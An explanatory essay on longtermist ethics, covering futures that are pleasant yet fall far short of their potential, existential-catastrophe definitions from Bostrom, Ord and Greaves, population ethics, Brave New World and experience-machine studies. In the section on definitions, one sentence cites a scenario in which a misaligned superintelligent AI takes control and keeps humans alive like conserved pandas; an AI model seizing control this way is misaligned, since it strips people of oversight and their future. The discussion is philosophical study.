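# How the long-run future could fall far short without becoming an obvious dystopia

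## What counts as a future that falls far short

Research on the long-run future of humanity has mostly dealt with disasters, such as a war, pandemic or technology that kills everyone, or a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. A smaller literature deals with futures in which humanity avoids these disasters and grows rich, and most people get most of what they want, but the outcome is still worth only a small fraction of what humanity could have achieved. Much of that literature grew out of the concept of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Philosophers disagree about which pleasant-looking futures meet this definition.

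*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, describes a very pleasant future that could still fall far short. The essay calls it common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it as they choose. All of them are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose from many cultures and ways of living. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

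Someone can call this world a large loss and still agree that it is very good, because they are comparing it with how much better it could have been. A hundred billion people is about twelve times today's population, but tiny next to the number that the resources of many star systems could support. The phrase "wonderfully happy" leaves open how much better lives could become, and whether happiness is all that a good life needs. The residents could easily miss these shortfalls. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people would have no particular wish for a larger society if it would not make existing people any better off.

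### Measuring value by gambles

Describing a future as achieving "a small fraction" of the possible value requires a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill define one using choices between gambles. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to nothing and no morally valuable successor takes its place, has value 0. The best feasible future, which humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, has value 1. They place it at the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over outcomes, so roughly one outcome in ten thousand would be better.

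On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise has an expected value of *p*. Any other future is worth *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as that gamble. For example, a future is worth less than 0.5 if an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is better than having it for certain. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future worth at least 0.5 is a mostly-great future, and one worth at least 0.9 is a near-best future, or eutopia. These cut-offs are conventions, and crossing one adds no extra value, so going from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.10 to 0.20.

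The method works only for moral views that rank gambles in an orderly way. Any two gambles must be comparable, so views on which some outcomes are incomparable get no such numbers. The ranking must be transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It must be continuous, so that some mixture of a better and a worse gamble is exactly as good as one in between. It must also satisfy independence, so that replacing one part of a gamble with something better always improves the gamble. A view need not be consequentialist to qualify. Someone can rank all outcomes this way and still think it wrong to break a promise or violate a right to bring about the best of them.

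Most people's first reaction to these gambles favours common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a later Forethought paper about priorities for the long term, reports its authors' common-sense intuition that no future could be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. The paper takes this as a sign that common-sense utopia has a significant fraction of the best possible value. Strictly, refusing the gamble implies only that common-sense utopia has more than 0.1% of that value, which is compatible with losing more than 99% of what was possible. Anyone who counts it as mostly great also has to refuse a gamble with even odds of the best possible future and extinction.

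Plenty of people would refuse that as well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their position is counterintuitive here. If they are right, a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of many futures that would be truly wonderful in absolute terms. A low score on this scale is therefore no evidence of misery. Common-sense utopia contains the same hundred billion happy people whether the best feasible future is twice as good or a million times as good, but its score is far lower in the second case.

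How far a future falls short of the best one depends on one's ethics. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia 0.8 of the best future's value on views that put a ceiling on how good a world can be, and 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling. Someone who accepts 0.0001 must regard a gamble with a 99.99% chance of extinction and a 0.01% chance of the best future as at least as good as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the view with no ceiling.

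### Wellbeing and population

These numbers depend heavily on two old disputes in moral philosophy. One is about what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that wellbeing depends only on how good or bad a person's conscious experiences are. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, whether or not getting it feels like anything. Objective-list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a life better in their own right.

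The three accounts rarely conflict today because money, education and health tend to make a person's life better on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement depends on present circumstances. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could make beings that feel bliss but know nothing, or beings that get everything they wish for but experience very little. Such a population might be near the best possible on one account and close to worthless on another.

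The other dispute belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare populations that differ in size and membership.

- On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Extra lives make the world better as long as they are worth living and nobody else loses by them.
- On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive level. A life below that level subtracts value, even if the person is glad to be alive.
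- Variable-value views combine total and average wellbeing. On typical versions, extra people matter a good deal while the population is small, and the average matters more as it grows.
- On person-affecting views, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Many who hold such a view conclude that nobody loses anything when a happy person is never born.

Suppose one future contains ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another contains a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, the second future is better, because its wellbeing sums to five trillion rather than one trillion. On a critical-level view that subtracts 10 from each person's wellbeing before summing, the first is better, with a total of 900 billion compared with minus five trillion. If no individual would exist in both futures, a person-affecting theorist may find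 no ground for preferring either.

The small size of common-sense utopia is therefore a grave defect on the total view, but may not be a defect at all on a person-affecting view. The choice of view also affects the bottom of the scale, because if people lose nothing by never existing, it is less clear how bad extinction is, and so how much better a future is for avoiding it.

### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

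In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks are global and allow no recovery. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific, but Bostrom calls it endurable for humanity as a whole because humanity could eventually recover.

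Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity, his term for a stage when people or their successors have far outgrown present human capacities. The cause might be exhausted resources, or a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to halt technological progress. Bostrom puts Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* in this class, although most of Huxley's characters are content. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity does arise, but it is an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. For example, one person's mind, uploaded to a computer, might shape the world to its own preferences. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably evolves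 until the things people value have vanished or survive only to a minuscule degree.

Bostrom saw that the word "desirable" makes the class of shrieks depend on ethics. The same events can be a triumph or an existential catastrophe, depending on whose good one counts. He points out that if a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that people alive today get to live in it, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster. Almost everyone now alive would be dead by then, unless life extension or cryonics saved them. He leaves open whether desirability does depend on this.

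In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom reorganised the scheme around technological maturity, meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them permanently.

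Common-sense utopia is hard to classify under either scheme. Its science keeps advancing, so it is neither a crunch nor a case of stagnation unless progress stops early. The remaining categories are the shriek and the flawed realisation. A world of a hundred billion happy people hardly seems dismal, but on the total view it may fall about as far short of the best feasible future as many tyrannies do.

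Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes permanent. Extinction leaves a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation remains intact but in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord also divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as the online reference entry *Dystopia* sets out.

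An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants but that persists because people cannot coordinate to leave it. For example, each person may do best by using up a shared resource whatever the others do, which leaves everyone poorer. In an enforced dystopia, some people want the arrangement and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people approve of the arrangement. They might, for example, never recognise a grave injustice in their way of life and so continue it indefinitely.

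Desired dystopias come closest to the futures at issue here, since the inhabitants' approval doesn't determine how valuable a future is. But it matters a great deal how much value a future must lack to count as a dystopia. Ord writes of "little or no value", whereas the entry defines a dystopia as a civilisation "devoid of most value". A future worth 0.4 lacks most of the value of the best feasible one but still has a great deal, so it would be strange to call it terrible.

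### Why the boundary is in dispute

Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines how to define existential catastrophe well. Human extinction alone is not an adequate definition, because humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe. The catastrophe has to be premature extinction. Even that need not be a catastrophe if other intelligent and sentient beings replace *Homo sapiens* and flourish. Many comparable losses involve no extinction. A nuclear war could permanently leave a small population at subsistence level, and climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which a misaligned superintelligent AI takes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps humans alive much as humans now conserve giant pandas.

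One alternative is to call any event an existential catastrophe if it in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves worries that this definition is too broad. Helping a stranger across the road could, by unpredictably changing who is born, lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. It seems odd to call the help itself a catastrophe.

She therefore leans towards a definition in terms of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. In simplified notation, an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

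$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X)$$

where $E$ is the expected value of the future beforehand, $E_C$ is its expected value given that *C* happens, and $E_X$ is its expected value given immediate, painless extinction. The fraction $\alpha$ is deliberately vague. Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

The choice of $\alpha$ affects whether an event that leads to a mediocre future counts as a catastrophe. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the expected value of the future is 0.4. With $\alpha$ at 50%, an event is a catastrophe if it pushes expected value below 0.2. With $\alpha$ at 90%, it has to push it below 0.04. An event that commits humanity to a future worth 0.1 is therefore a catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%.

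Expected value is also a different benchmark from the best feasible future. If the future was only ever likely to be worth 0.1, settling into such a future loses nothing in expectation and is not an existential catastrophe, even though nine-tenths of the achievable value is missing. This seems to be the main reason a future can fall far short without counting as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom and Ord both speak of lost *potential* instead. Greaves considers defining potential as the best future still possible, but objects with the example of a global dictatorship that has about a 1% chance of falling. A very good future is still possible, so by this definition little potential has been lost. Yet an expected value of 0.4 would drop to 0.004 if the dictatorship itself is worth nothing and there is a 1% chance of full recovery. She also considers defining potential as the value we should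 expect if humanity acts as well as it can. That would exclude the scenarios that worry people, since a permanent dictatorship is bad largely because we don't expect humanity to act well under it. She concludes that a workable notion of potential amounts to the same thing as expected value.

Greaves uses premature extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe is, so people who doubt that extinction would be very bad will need a different one. Some doubt it on person-affecting grounds, others because they give priority to suffering or because of what humans do to other animals. The word "event" is also a problem, because if humanity never settles space, there may be no moment at which it failed to. Greaves remarks that someone could regard successful settlement as an enormous gain without counting the failure ever to achieve it as a catastrophe, because the failure is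 literally a non-event.

### Trajectory changes and disappointing futures

Because the boundary is unclear, some researchers prefer terms that do not depend on it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead introduced one such term, "trajectory change", to the discussion in 2013. It means a lasting change in how good the future is at each time, as distinct from whether there is a future at all. The change can be for better or worse, and it can be small. A reform that made every later century 2% better would qualify, though failing to adopt it would not be an existential catastrophe.

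*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the distinction a precise form. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and treat the value after a catastrophe as zero. Compare an action $x$ with a baseline $b$ in which one wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is

$$(P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The paper calls the left-hand term the action's existential impact and the right-hand term its trajectory impact. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the future is worth 0.30 if it does. Raising the chance to 84% adds 0.04 × 0.30, or 0.012. Raising the value to 0.33 adds 0.80 × 0.03, or 0.024. In this example, modestly improving the future if humanity avoids catastrophe is worth twice as much as a fairly large reduction in risk, though some other starting numbers would reverse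 the result.

The split leaves the boundary problem in place, because someone still has to decide which outcomes count as catastrophes before calculating $P$. A permanent dictatorship makes the future worse in a lasting way, so it is a trajectory change in the broad sense, but the formula places it under existential impact if one classes it as a catastrophe. The total is the same wherever one draws the boundary, as long as one values outcomes consistently and gives catastrophes their actual value.

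Michael Dickens introduced the term "disappointing future" in 2020 for a future in which humanity does not go extinct and civilisation neither collapses nor becomes a dystopia, but humanity never realises its potential. His main example is close to what many people would predict for the next thousand years: about ten billion people, no poverty, somewhat happier lives, and no settlements on other planets. Dickens grants that such a future might technically count as an existential catastrophe. He keeps the terms separate because people who work on existential risk nearly always concentrate on near-term extinction and global disasters, and measures against those may do little to prevent a disappointing future.

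A disappointing future is a whole future, whereas a trajectory change is a difference between futures and an existential catastrophe is an event. One bad decision could cause a disappointing future, and if that decision destroyed enough expected value, it would be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition. Centuries of ordinary choices could also cause one, without anyone being able to identify a moment when the loss occurred.

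## Fictional dystopias and societies content with too little

Many people first meet the idea of a permanently bad society in fiction. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) follows Winston Smith, a minor official who secretly hates the Party that rules his country. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government grows people in bottles to fit their future jobs and keeps them happy. Ursula Le Guin's short story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973) describes a joyful city whose good fortune depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement. The stories differ in who suffers, who knows about it and, in terms of Ord's typology, who wants the arrangement to continue.

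| Work | Victims | Who knows | What keeps it in place | Ord's type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | Nearly everyone outside the ruling elite | Many feel the harm, but false records leave them nothing to compare it with | Surveillance, torture, and control of records and language | Enforced |
| *Brave New World* | Embryos and children whom the state stunts, and so nearly every adult | Ten World Controllers and a few misfits | Engineered wants, a pleasant drug, and exile for dissenters | Desired, though the rulers manufacture the desire |
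| "Omelas" | One child | Everyone past childhood | The belief that freeing the child would ruin the city | Desired, if it is a dystopia at all |

Orwell's Party keeps people poor on purpose. It uses up surplus production in endless war, because comfortable and educated people might realise that they don't need their rulers. Such a world has little value on any mainstream theory of wellbeing.

Omelas is harder to classify. Its citizens learn about the child when they are about eight to twelve years old. Most are sickened, then gradually persuade themselves that the child is too damaged to enjoy freedom. Nobody rescues the child, though a few citizens leave the city for good.

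If 100,000 citizens have a wellbeing of 100 each and the child has a wellbeing of minus 10,000, the child's misery lowers the city's total by only 0.1%. A reader can still find the bargain unforgivable, because it may be wrong to treat a child this way whatever the total. But on the total view, Omelas has nearly all the value it would have without the child's suffering, whereas Ord's dystopias have little or no value. Common-sense utopia is the reverse case, since it contains no one to pity but, on the total view, may lose almost all the value that was possible.

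### How Huxley's World State keeps people content

Huxley's World State rules two billion people and has abolished pregnancy, the family and old age. Workers in its hatcheries split one egg into as many as ninety-six identical embryos and sort the embryos into five castes, from Alphas, who do the intellectual work, down to Epsilons, who do the simplest labour. Lower-caste embryos get less oxygen, which stunts their brains. Nurses let Delta infants reach for books and flowers, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks so that they grow up with no wish to read or to enjoy the countryside for free. Beta children hear recordings in their sleep that teach them to be glad they are not Alphas, because Alphas work so hard.

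By adulthood, people want almost exactly what the state supplies. They have manageable work, sport, casual sex, films that stimulate all the senses, and soma, a drug that relieves unhappiness without causing a hangover. They stay youthful until about sixty and then die quickly and without fear.

Mustapha Mond, one of the World Controllers, knows what this society has given up. He left a promising career in physics and keeps forbidden books in a safe. He blocks a biology paper that he finds brilliant because it might lead some higher-caste readers to stop believing in happiness as the highest good and conclude that the purpose of life is a richer consciousness or greater knowledge. Mond thinks this conclusion is quite possibly true.

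In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the World Controller Mustapha Mond defends the caste system by describing two past experiments. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with 22,000 Alphas, who soon fought a civil war because nobody wanted the menial jobs. After 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. In Ireland, a four-hour working day led only to unrest and greater use of the drug soma.

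The World State rarely needs force. When a crowd of Deltas riots over its soma ration, the police spray soma vapour and play a soothing speech. The state sends people who become too individual to live on islands with others like themselves, and Mond calls this a reward. Ord's typology classifies societies by who wants them, but not by how people came to want them. Nearly everyone in the World State would vote to keep it, because the state deliberately produces very few people who might vote otherwise.

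### What Huxley was warning about

The bioethicist Leon Kass reads *Brave New World* as a forecast. He thinks technical mastery over human nature will inevitably lead to mediocrity, drug-induced contentment and "souls without loves and longings". Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) agrees that Huxley's static, totalitarian, caste-bound and culturally barren society is dreadful. But it calls the people there "subhuman rather than posthuman". Their lifespans and bodies are normal, while their intellectual, emotional and moral faculties are stunted. The Controllers have used technology to cripple people rather than enhance them.

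Bostrom's remedy is to defend each person's freedom to decide which technologies to use on themselves and, within limits, on their future children. That would stop a ruler like Mond, but it might not stop a population from drifting into the same condition by choice. Bostrom accepts that some people might turn themselves into degraded posthumans, and he would respond with education, persuasion and cultural reform instead of a ban. Those measures work only while enough people still see the change as a degradation. If several generations of parents chose calmer and more easily satisfied children, few people might still see it that way.

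The philosopher Hans Jonas worried that people who redesign their descendants hold them in a kind of bondage. Bostrom replies that if later generations would rather be less intelligent or less healthy, they will have the means to make themselves so. His reply is convincing for changes that expand people's abilities, but it doesn't apply to the Delta infants, who lose both the ability and the wish to reverse what the nurses did. For the long-run future, whether a change can be reversed may matter more than whether it is natural.

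### Three verdicts on engineered contentment

For a hedonist, if the World State's people feel as good as they seem to, most of them are better off than most people today, who have to cope with poverty, illness, loneliness and the fear of death. A hedonist would still object that the Controllers hold back science, so pleasures never improve and lives never get longer, and that an Epsilon's stunted brain may be capable of less enjoyment than a healthy one. The World State could therefore be better than the present and still fall far short of the best feasible future.

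On the simplest preference-satisfaction theory, the society is close to ideal, since people want what they get. Many philosophers distrust such "adaptive" preferences, which people form because of what is available to them. A revised theory could count only what people would want if they were well informed and thinking clearly. That might work for an Alpha, who could read the banned biology paper and change his mind. It makes little sense for an Epsilon, who would have to be a very different person to meet that condition.

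Another repair is to say that nobody benefits when someone gives them a desire and then satisfies it, so the Controllers' achievement has no value. But all of a new person's desires are new, so this repair also removes most of the reason to think that creating happy people makes the world better.

Objective-list theorists judge the World State more harshly because it has almost no knowledge, art, love or self-direction. Mond admits that the Controllers sacrificed truth and beauty for comfort. Most objective lists also include pleasure, so its citizens' lives still have some value. How much depends on the weight one gives pleasure and on whether pleasure in trivial things counts.

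Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more extreme case, a future full of "happiness machines", which are blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Unlike Huxley's characters, they give a hedonist no grounds for objection, because their designers made them feel as good as possible. An objective-list theorist might say that such a future has lost almost everything of value.

The opposite mistake could be just as serious. A civilisation might fill its territory with people who live rich lives of striving, understanding and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if conscious experience is all that matters, this could be a tremendous waste of resources that could have supported happiness machines. For a preference theorist, whether it is a waste depends on what the machines would want. If they wanted only to go on feeling happy, they would get everything they wanted, but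 if they wanted nothing, they would have no preferences to satisfy.

The inhabitants of either civilisation would have no reason to complain. Refusing to build happiness machines is no safer than building them, since either choice could lose most of the achievable value. If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that split its resources equally between the two kinds of life would get roughly half the achievable value on each theory, which is barely enough for a mostly-great future.

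### The experience machine

Much of the case against hedonism rests on a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces his later version, from 1989. A machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would connect for the rest of your life and forget that you had done so. Everyone else can connect too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to help them. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

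Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to first-year university students, and 66 of 79 (84%) chose reality over the machine. Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that 71% chose reality in a shorter version. A popular preference doesn't prove that contact with reality makes a life go better, so philosophers usually present the argument as an inference to the best explanation. They argue that so many people care about reality because it does make a life better. The strength of the argument depends on how well this explanation compares with its rivals.

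In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), de Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in an experience machine. In the wording quoted by *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022), the machine's operators apologise for connecting the wrong person. The participant can stay, with no memory of the conversation, or go back to real life. De Brigard told a third of the students nothing about their real life, and 54% of them chose to leave. Of the third told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, only 13% chose to leave. Of the third told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to leave.

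If people cared about reality above all, most should have left regardless of what awaited them, and if they cared only about how pleasant their lives were, nearly everyone told about Monaco should have gone there. De Brigard concludes that people dislike abandoning the life they have known, whether virtual or real. This is an example of status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

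Summaries of this research often misleadingly compare the 13% with the large majority who refuse to enter Nozick's machine, though the 13% were choosing between a pleasant life and prison. The students who were told nothing about their real lives make a fairer comparison, and slightly more than half of them left. That result also fits poorly with de Brigard's view, because most should have stayed if they were attached to the life they knew and indifferent to reality. With only about 24 students in each group, the true share who would leave could be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

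In another version, de Brigard stressed how unfamiliar the real life would be, and 59% stayed in the machine. Smith (2011) ran a similar test on a broader group in two countries and found 71%. Smith also criticised de Brigard's small samples and argued that his scenarios treat relationships with other people differently from Nozick's. Weijers accepts that this difference may exaggerate the bias, but still thinks the bias is real.

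Weijers tried to design a fairer test. He asked participants about a stranger who had already spent half his life in the machine and had most of his best experiences there. This time 55% favoured the machine. In an earlier run, 60% favoured it when the stranger had this history and 48% when he did not, which suggests that familiarity matters. Weijers concludes that his version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to wellbeing.

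About a third of the participants who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Philosophers did no better than laypeople in a study by Löhr (2018), where failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

Staying with a familiar life isn't always a mistake, either. Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that it can be fully rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. If he is right, a student who turned down Monaco may have done so out of loyalty to friends and projects. This does little to help hedonists, because such a student cares about something besides pleasure.

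Newer versions of the thought experiment ask people to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one inside a machine. Rowland (2017) found that more than 90% preferred the real one, but he didn't let participants answer that the two were equally good. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, anyone with even a slight doubt about hedonism should pick the real life, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. The comparison may show that reality has some value, but it can't show how much pleasure reality is worth, which one would need to know to judge a society that has given up knowledge and freedom for contentment.

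Huxley's characters live in a real world among real people, not in an experience machine. Someone could accept everything Nozick says about reality and still find nothing wrong with the World State, unless they also valued knowledge, autonomy or deep attachment. Hindriks and Douven tested a variation closer to soma, replacing the machine with a pill that improves how people feel without changing what they perceive. While 29% chose the machine, 53% chose the pill. A society could therefore adopt engineered contentment with majority support.

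Status quo bias also makes popular approval a poor guide to a society's value. People raised in a contented but diminished society would probably vote to stay in it and people today would probably vote against joining it, but both groups might just prefer what they know.

### What a plot needs

A story about a bad society needs somebody to notice what is wrong with it. Huxley has John, who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare and claims the right to be unhappy, and Mond, who argues with him. Orwell has Winston and his torturer, O'Brien, and Le Guin has the child and the people who walk away. Huxley would have no story without John, Mond's private doubts and the handful of exiles, but the World State would be almost exactly as good or bad without them.

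A real society could lose most of its potential value without any such characters. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because people find them unnatural or fear they will undermine social order, much as nearly every country today bans most recreational drugs. The legislators could be kind and popular, and citizens would not miss an experience that nobody they knew had ever had.

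In another example, almost everyone lives the same excellent life, which designers have optimised for wellbeing. A novelist would struggle to find a victim in this future, but it could still lose almost all its value if diversity matters a great deal.

### Reasoning from stories

In a 2007 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence. He had noticed that people often brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when he raised the subject of advanced AI. They didn't think the films were true, but they still used them as a starting point.

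Yudkowsky objects that authors choose events to make a good story, so an event's appearance in fiction is no reason to expect it in reality. Authors must also commit to specific details, whereas a forecaster should spread probability over many possibilities. He jokingly illustrates the difference with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. Each extra detail makes a scenario more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. People who start from a film and adjust for its inaccuracies also tend to stay too close to it, as people in psychology experiments do with an arbitrary number they have just seen.

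Huxley invented the Cyprus experiment in *Brave New World*, including its 19,000 deaths, so it is not evidence that a society of highly capable people would fall apart without an underclass, though a reader may finish the book thinking so. He could just as easily have had the Alphas take turns doing the menial work. Kass also relies on fiction when he tells people to read Huxley to see where mastery over human nature will lead. Bostrom calls Kass's claim that this outcome is inevitable unsupported as a prediction, and a novel cannot support it.

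Stories can still change what people think. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested this in three experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 272 adults to *The Hunger Games*, in which a government forces children to fight to the death on television, to a similar story, *Divergent*, or to no media. The fiction groups read about 1,700 words from the start of their novel and watched film clips. Everyone rated how justified various actions would be against a government that people perceive as unjust, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

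The two later experiments involved about 700 college-age participants. Both included a *Hunger Games* group and a group with no media. One added a group that watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* action films, and the other added a group that read and watched news about violent anti-government protests in Thailand.

When Jones and Paris pooled the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 after *The Hunger Games* and 20 with no media. The averages were 27 and 21 for violent protest, and 34 and 28 for property damage. Ratings of civil disobedience hardly differed, at 73 and 74. In an article for Good Authority, Jones and Paris describe the increases in support for violence as about seven or eight percentage points, which refers to the change in average ratings and not the share of participants who changed their minds. Jones and Paris found no evidence for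 the common belief that dystopian fiction reduces trust in politics.

The pooled effect on attitudes toward violence is fairly convincing, but some of the underlying comparisons are weaker. In the third experiment, ratings of both violent protest and armed rebellion were 5 points higher after *The Hunger Games* than with no media, but neither difference was statistically significant. The *Fast and Furious* clips had no significant effect, which Jones and Paris take as evidence that violent images alone do not change attitudes. But viewers also found those clips much less interesting, rating their interest at 29 on a 100-point scale, compared with 54 for *The Hunger Games*. A gripping film without dystopian politics would have been a better test. Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that dystopian stories alone would lead anyone to fight.

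Defenders of dystopian fiction can reply that it trains people to notice real warning signs. Readers of Orwell have words for mass surveillance and falsified records, and may object to them sooner. This is a good reply even if Yudkowsky's argument is right, because a story can describe a mechanism worth guarding against without being a likely forecast. Huxley describes how rulers could keep power with very little violence by shaping what people want. Judging whether anyone could do this to a real population requires evidence from outside the novel.

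Yudkowsky objects to using fiction to predict what will happen. Thought experiments are fictional too, but philosophers use them mainly to ask what is valuable. Philosophers can also rewrite a scenario to see whether people's judgements change, as de Brigard did.

Dystopian fiction may still teach readers to look for the wrong warning signs. Jones and Paris tested stories with cruel rulers and brave rebels, and found that they made people more willing to justify rebellion. That willingness would be of little use in a society where nobody is cruel but the best goods are missing. Readers who have learned to look for fear and oppression might even find their absence reassuring, though the experiments did not test this. In a contented society, restrictions on what people may ask or publish would be a more useful warning sign. In *Brave New World*, Mond bans a biologist's paper, orders his staff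 to keep the man under supervision, and notes that he may have to be transferred to St Helena.

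## A prosperous civilisation that stays small

A society could have all the freedom and knowledge that Huxley's Controllers suppressed and still use only a tiny part of the resources within its reach. Michael Dickens's main example of a disappointing future, in which about ten billion prosperous people never settle another planet, is of this kind. He calls it the "naively extrapolated future" because it simply extends the trends of the past few centuries, and he doubts that it is the likeliest outcome. (He also assumes that people go on ignoring the suffering of wild animals, which is a separate flaw.)

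As with common-sense utopia, the small size of this future is a grave loss on the total view but perhaps no defect on a person-affecting view. People who hold these two views can agree about what happens in it and still disagree about whether it matters that many more people could have lived.

### The argument from scale

Stars are giving off energy that supports nobody, and no later civilisation can get it back. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives that energy could support. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and took it to contain about $10^{13}$ stars. A civilisation that built a planet-sized computer around each star might get $10^{42}$ operations per second from it. Simulating a human brain might take $10^{17}$ operations per second. The number of human minds that the supercluster could run at once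 is therefore about

$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each simulated person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means about $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or very roughly $10^{29}$ fewer per second. Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for readers who doubt that a computer could be conscious. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, so each second of delay means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

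Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than expanding quickly. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A civilisation that never leaves Earth loses far more than one that leaves late, because the loss continues until the stars burn out. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, writers now mostly use Bostrom's phrase for failed or flawed expansion rather than the delay he wrote about.

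*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives rough estimates of the number of future lives, based on another researcher's figures for how long civilisation would last and how many people it could support.

| Where civilisation lives | Future lives, biological only | Future lives if digital life is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | $10^{14}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Solar System | $10^{27}$ | $10^{30}$ |
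| Milky Way | $10^{36}$ | $10^{45}$ |

The figure of $10^{14}$ assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, in line with other mammal species. If ten billion people lived in each century until Earth became uninhabitable, in about a billion years, the total would be $10^{17}$. Even that is $10^{19}$ times smaller than the biological figure for the Milky Way.

Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the value of the best feasible future, unless someone else would have put the other galaxies to excellent use. An Earthbound civilisation and a galactic one would both achieve almost none of the possible value, although the galactic one might contain $10^{22}$ times as many lives.

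Bostrom argues that someone can accept the argument from scale without being a utilitarian. They might think, for example, that a good life consists of relationships, character and the appreciation of beauty. They only have to agree that a good life counts for no less when many other people also have good lives, or when it happens later. Even these conditions can be relaxed. If diversity is part of what makes a world good, extra people may add less and less of it, but the loss from staying small is still enormous as long as some other important part of the good keeps growing with the population.

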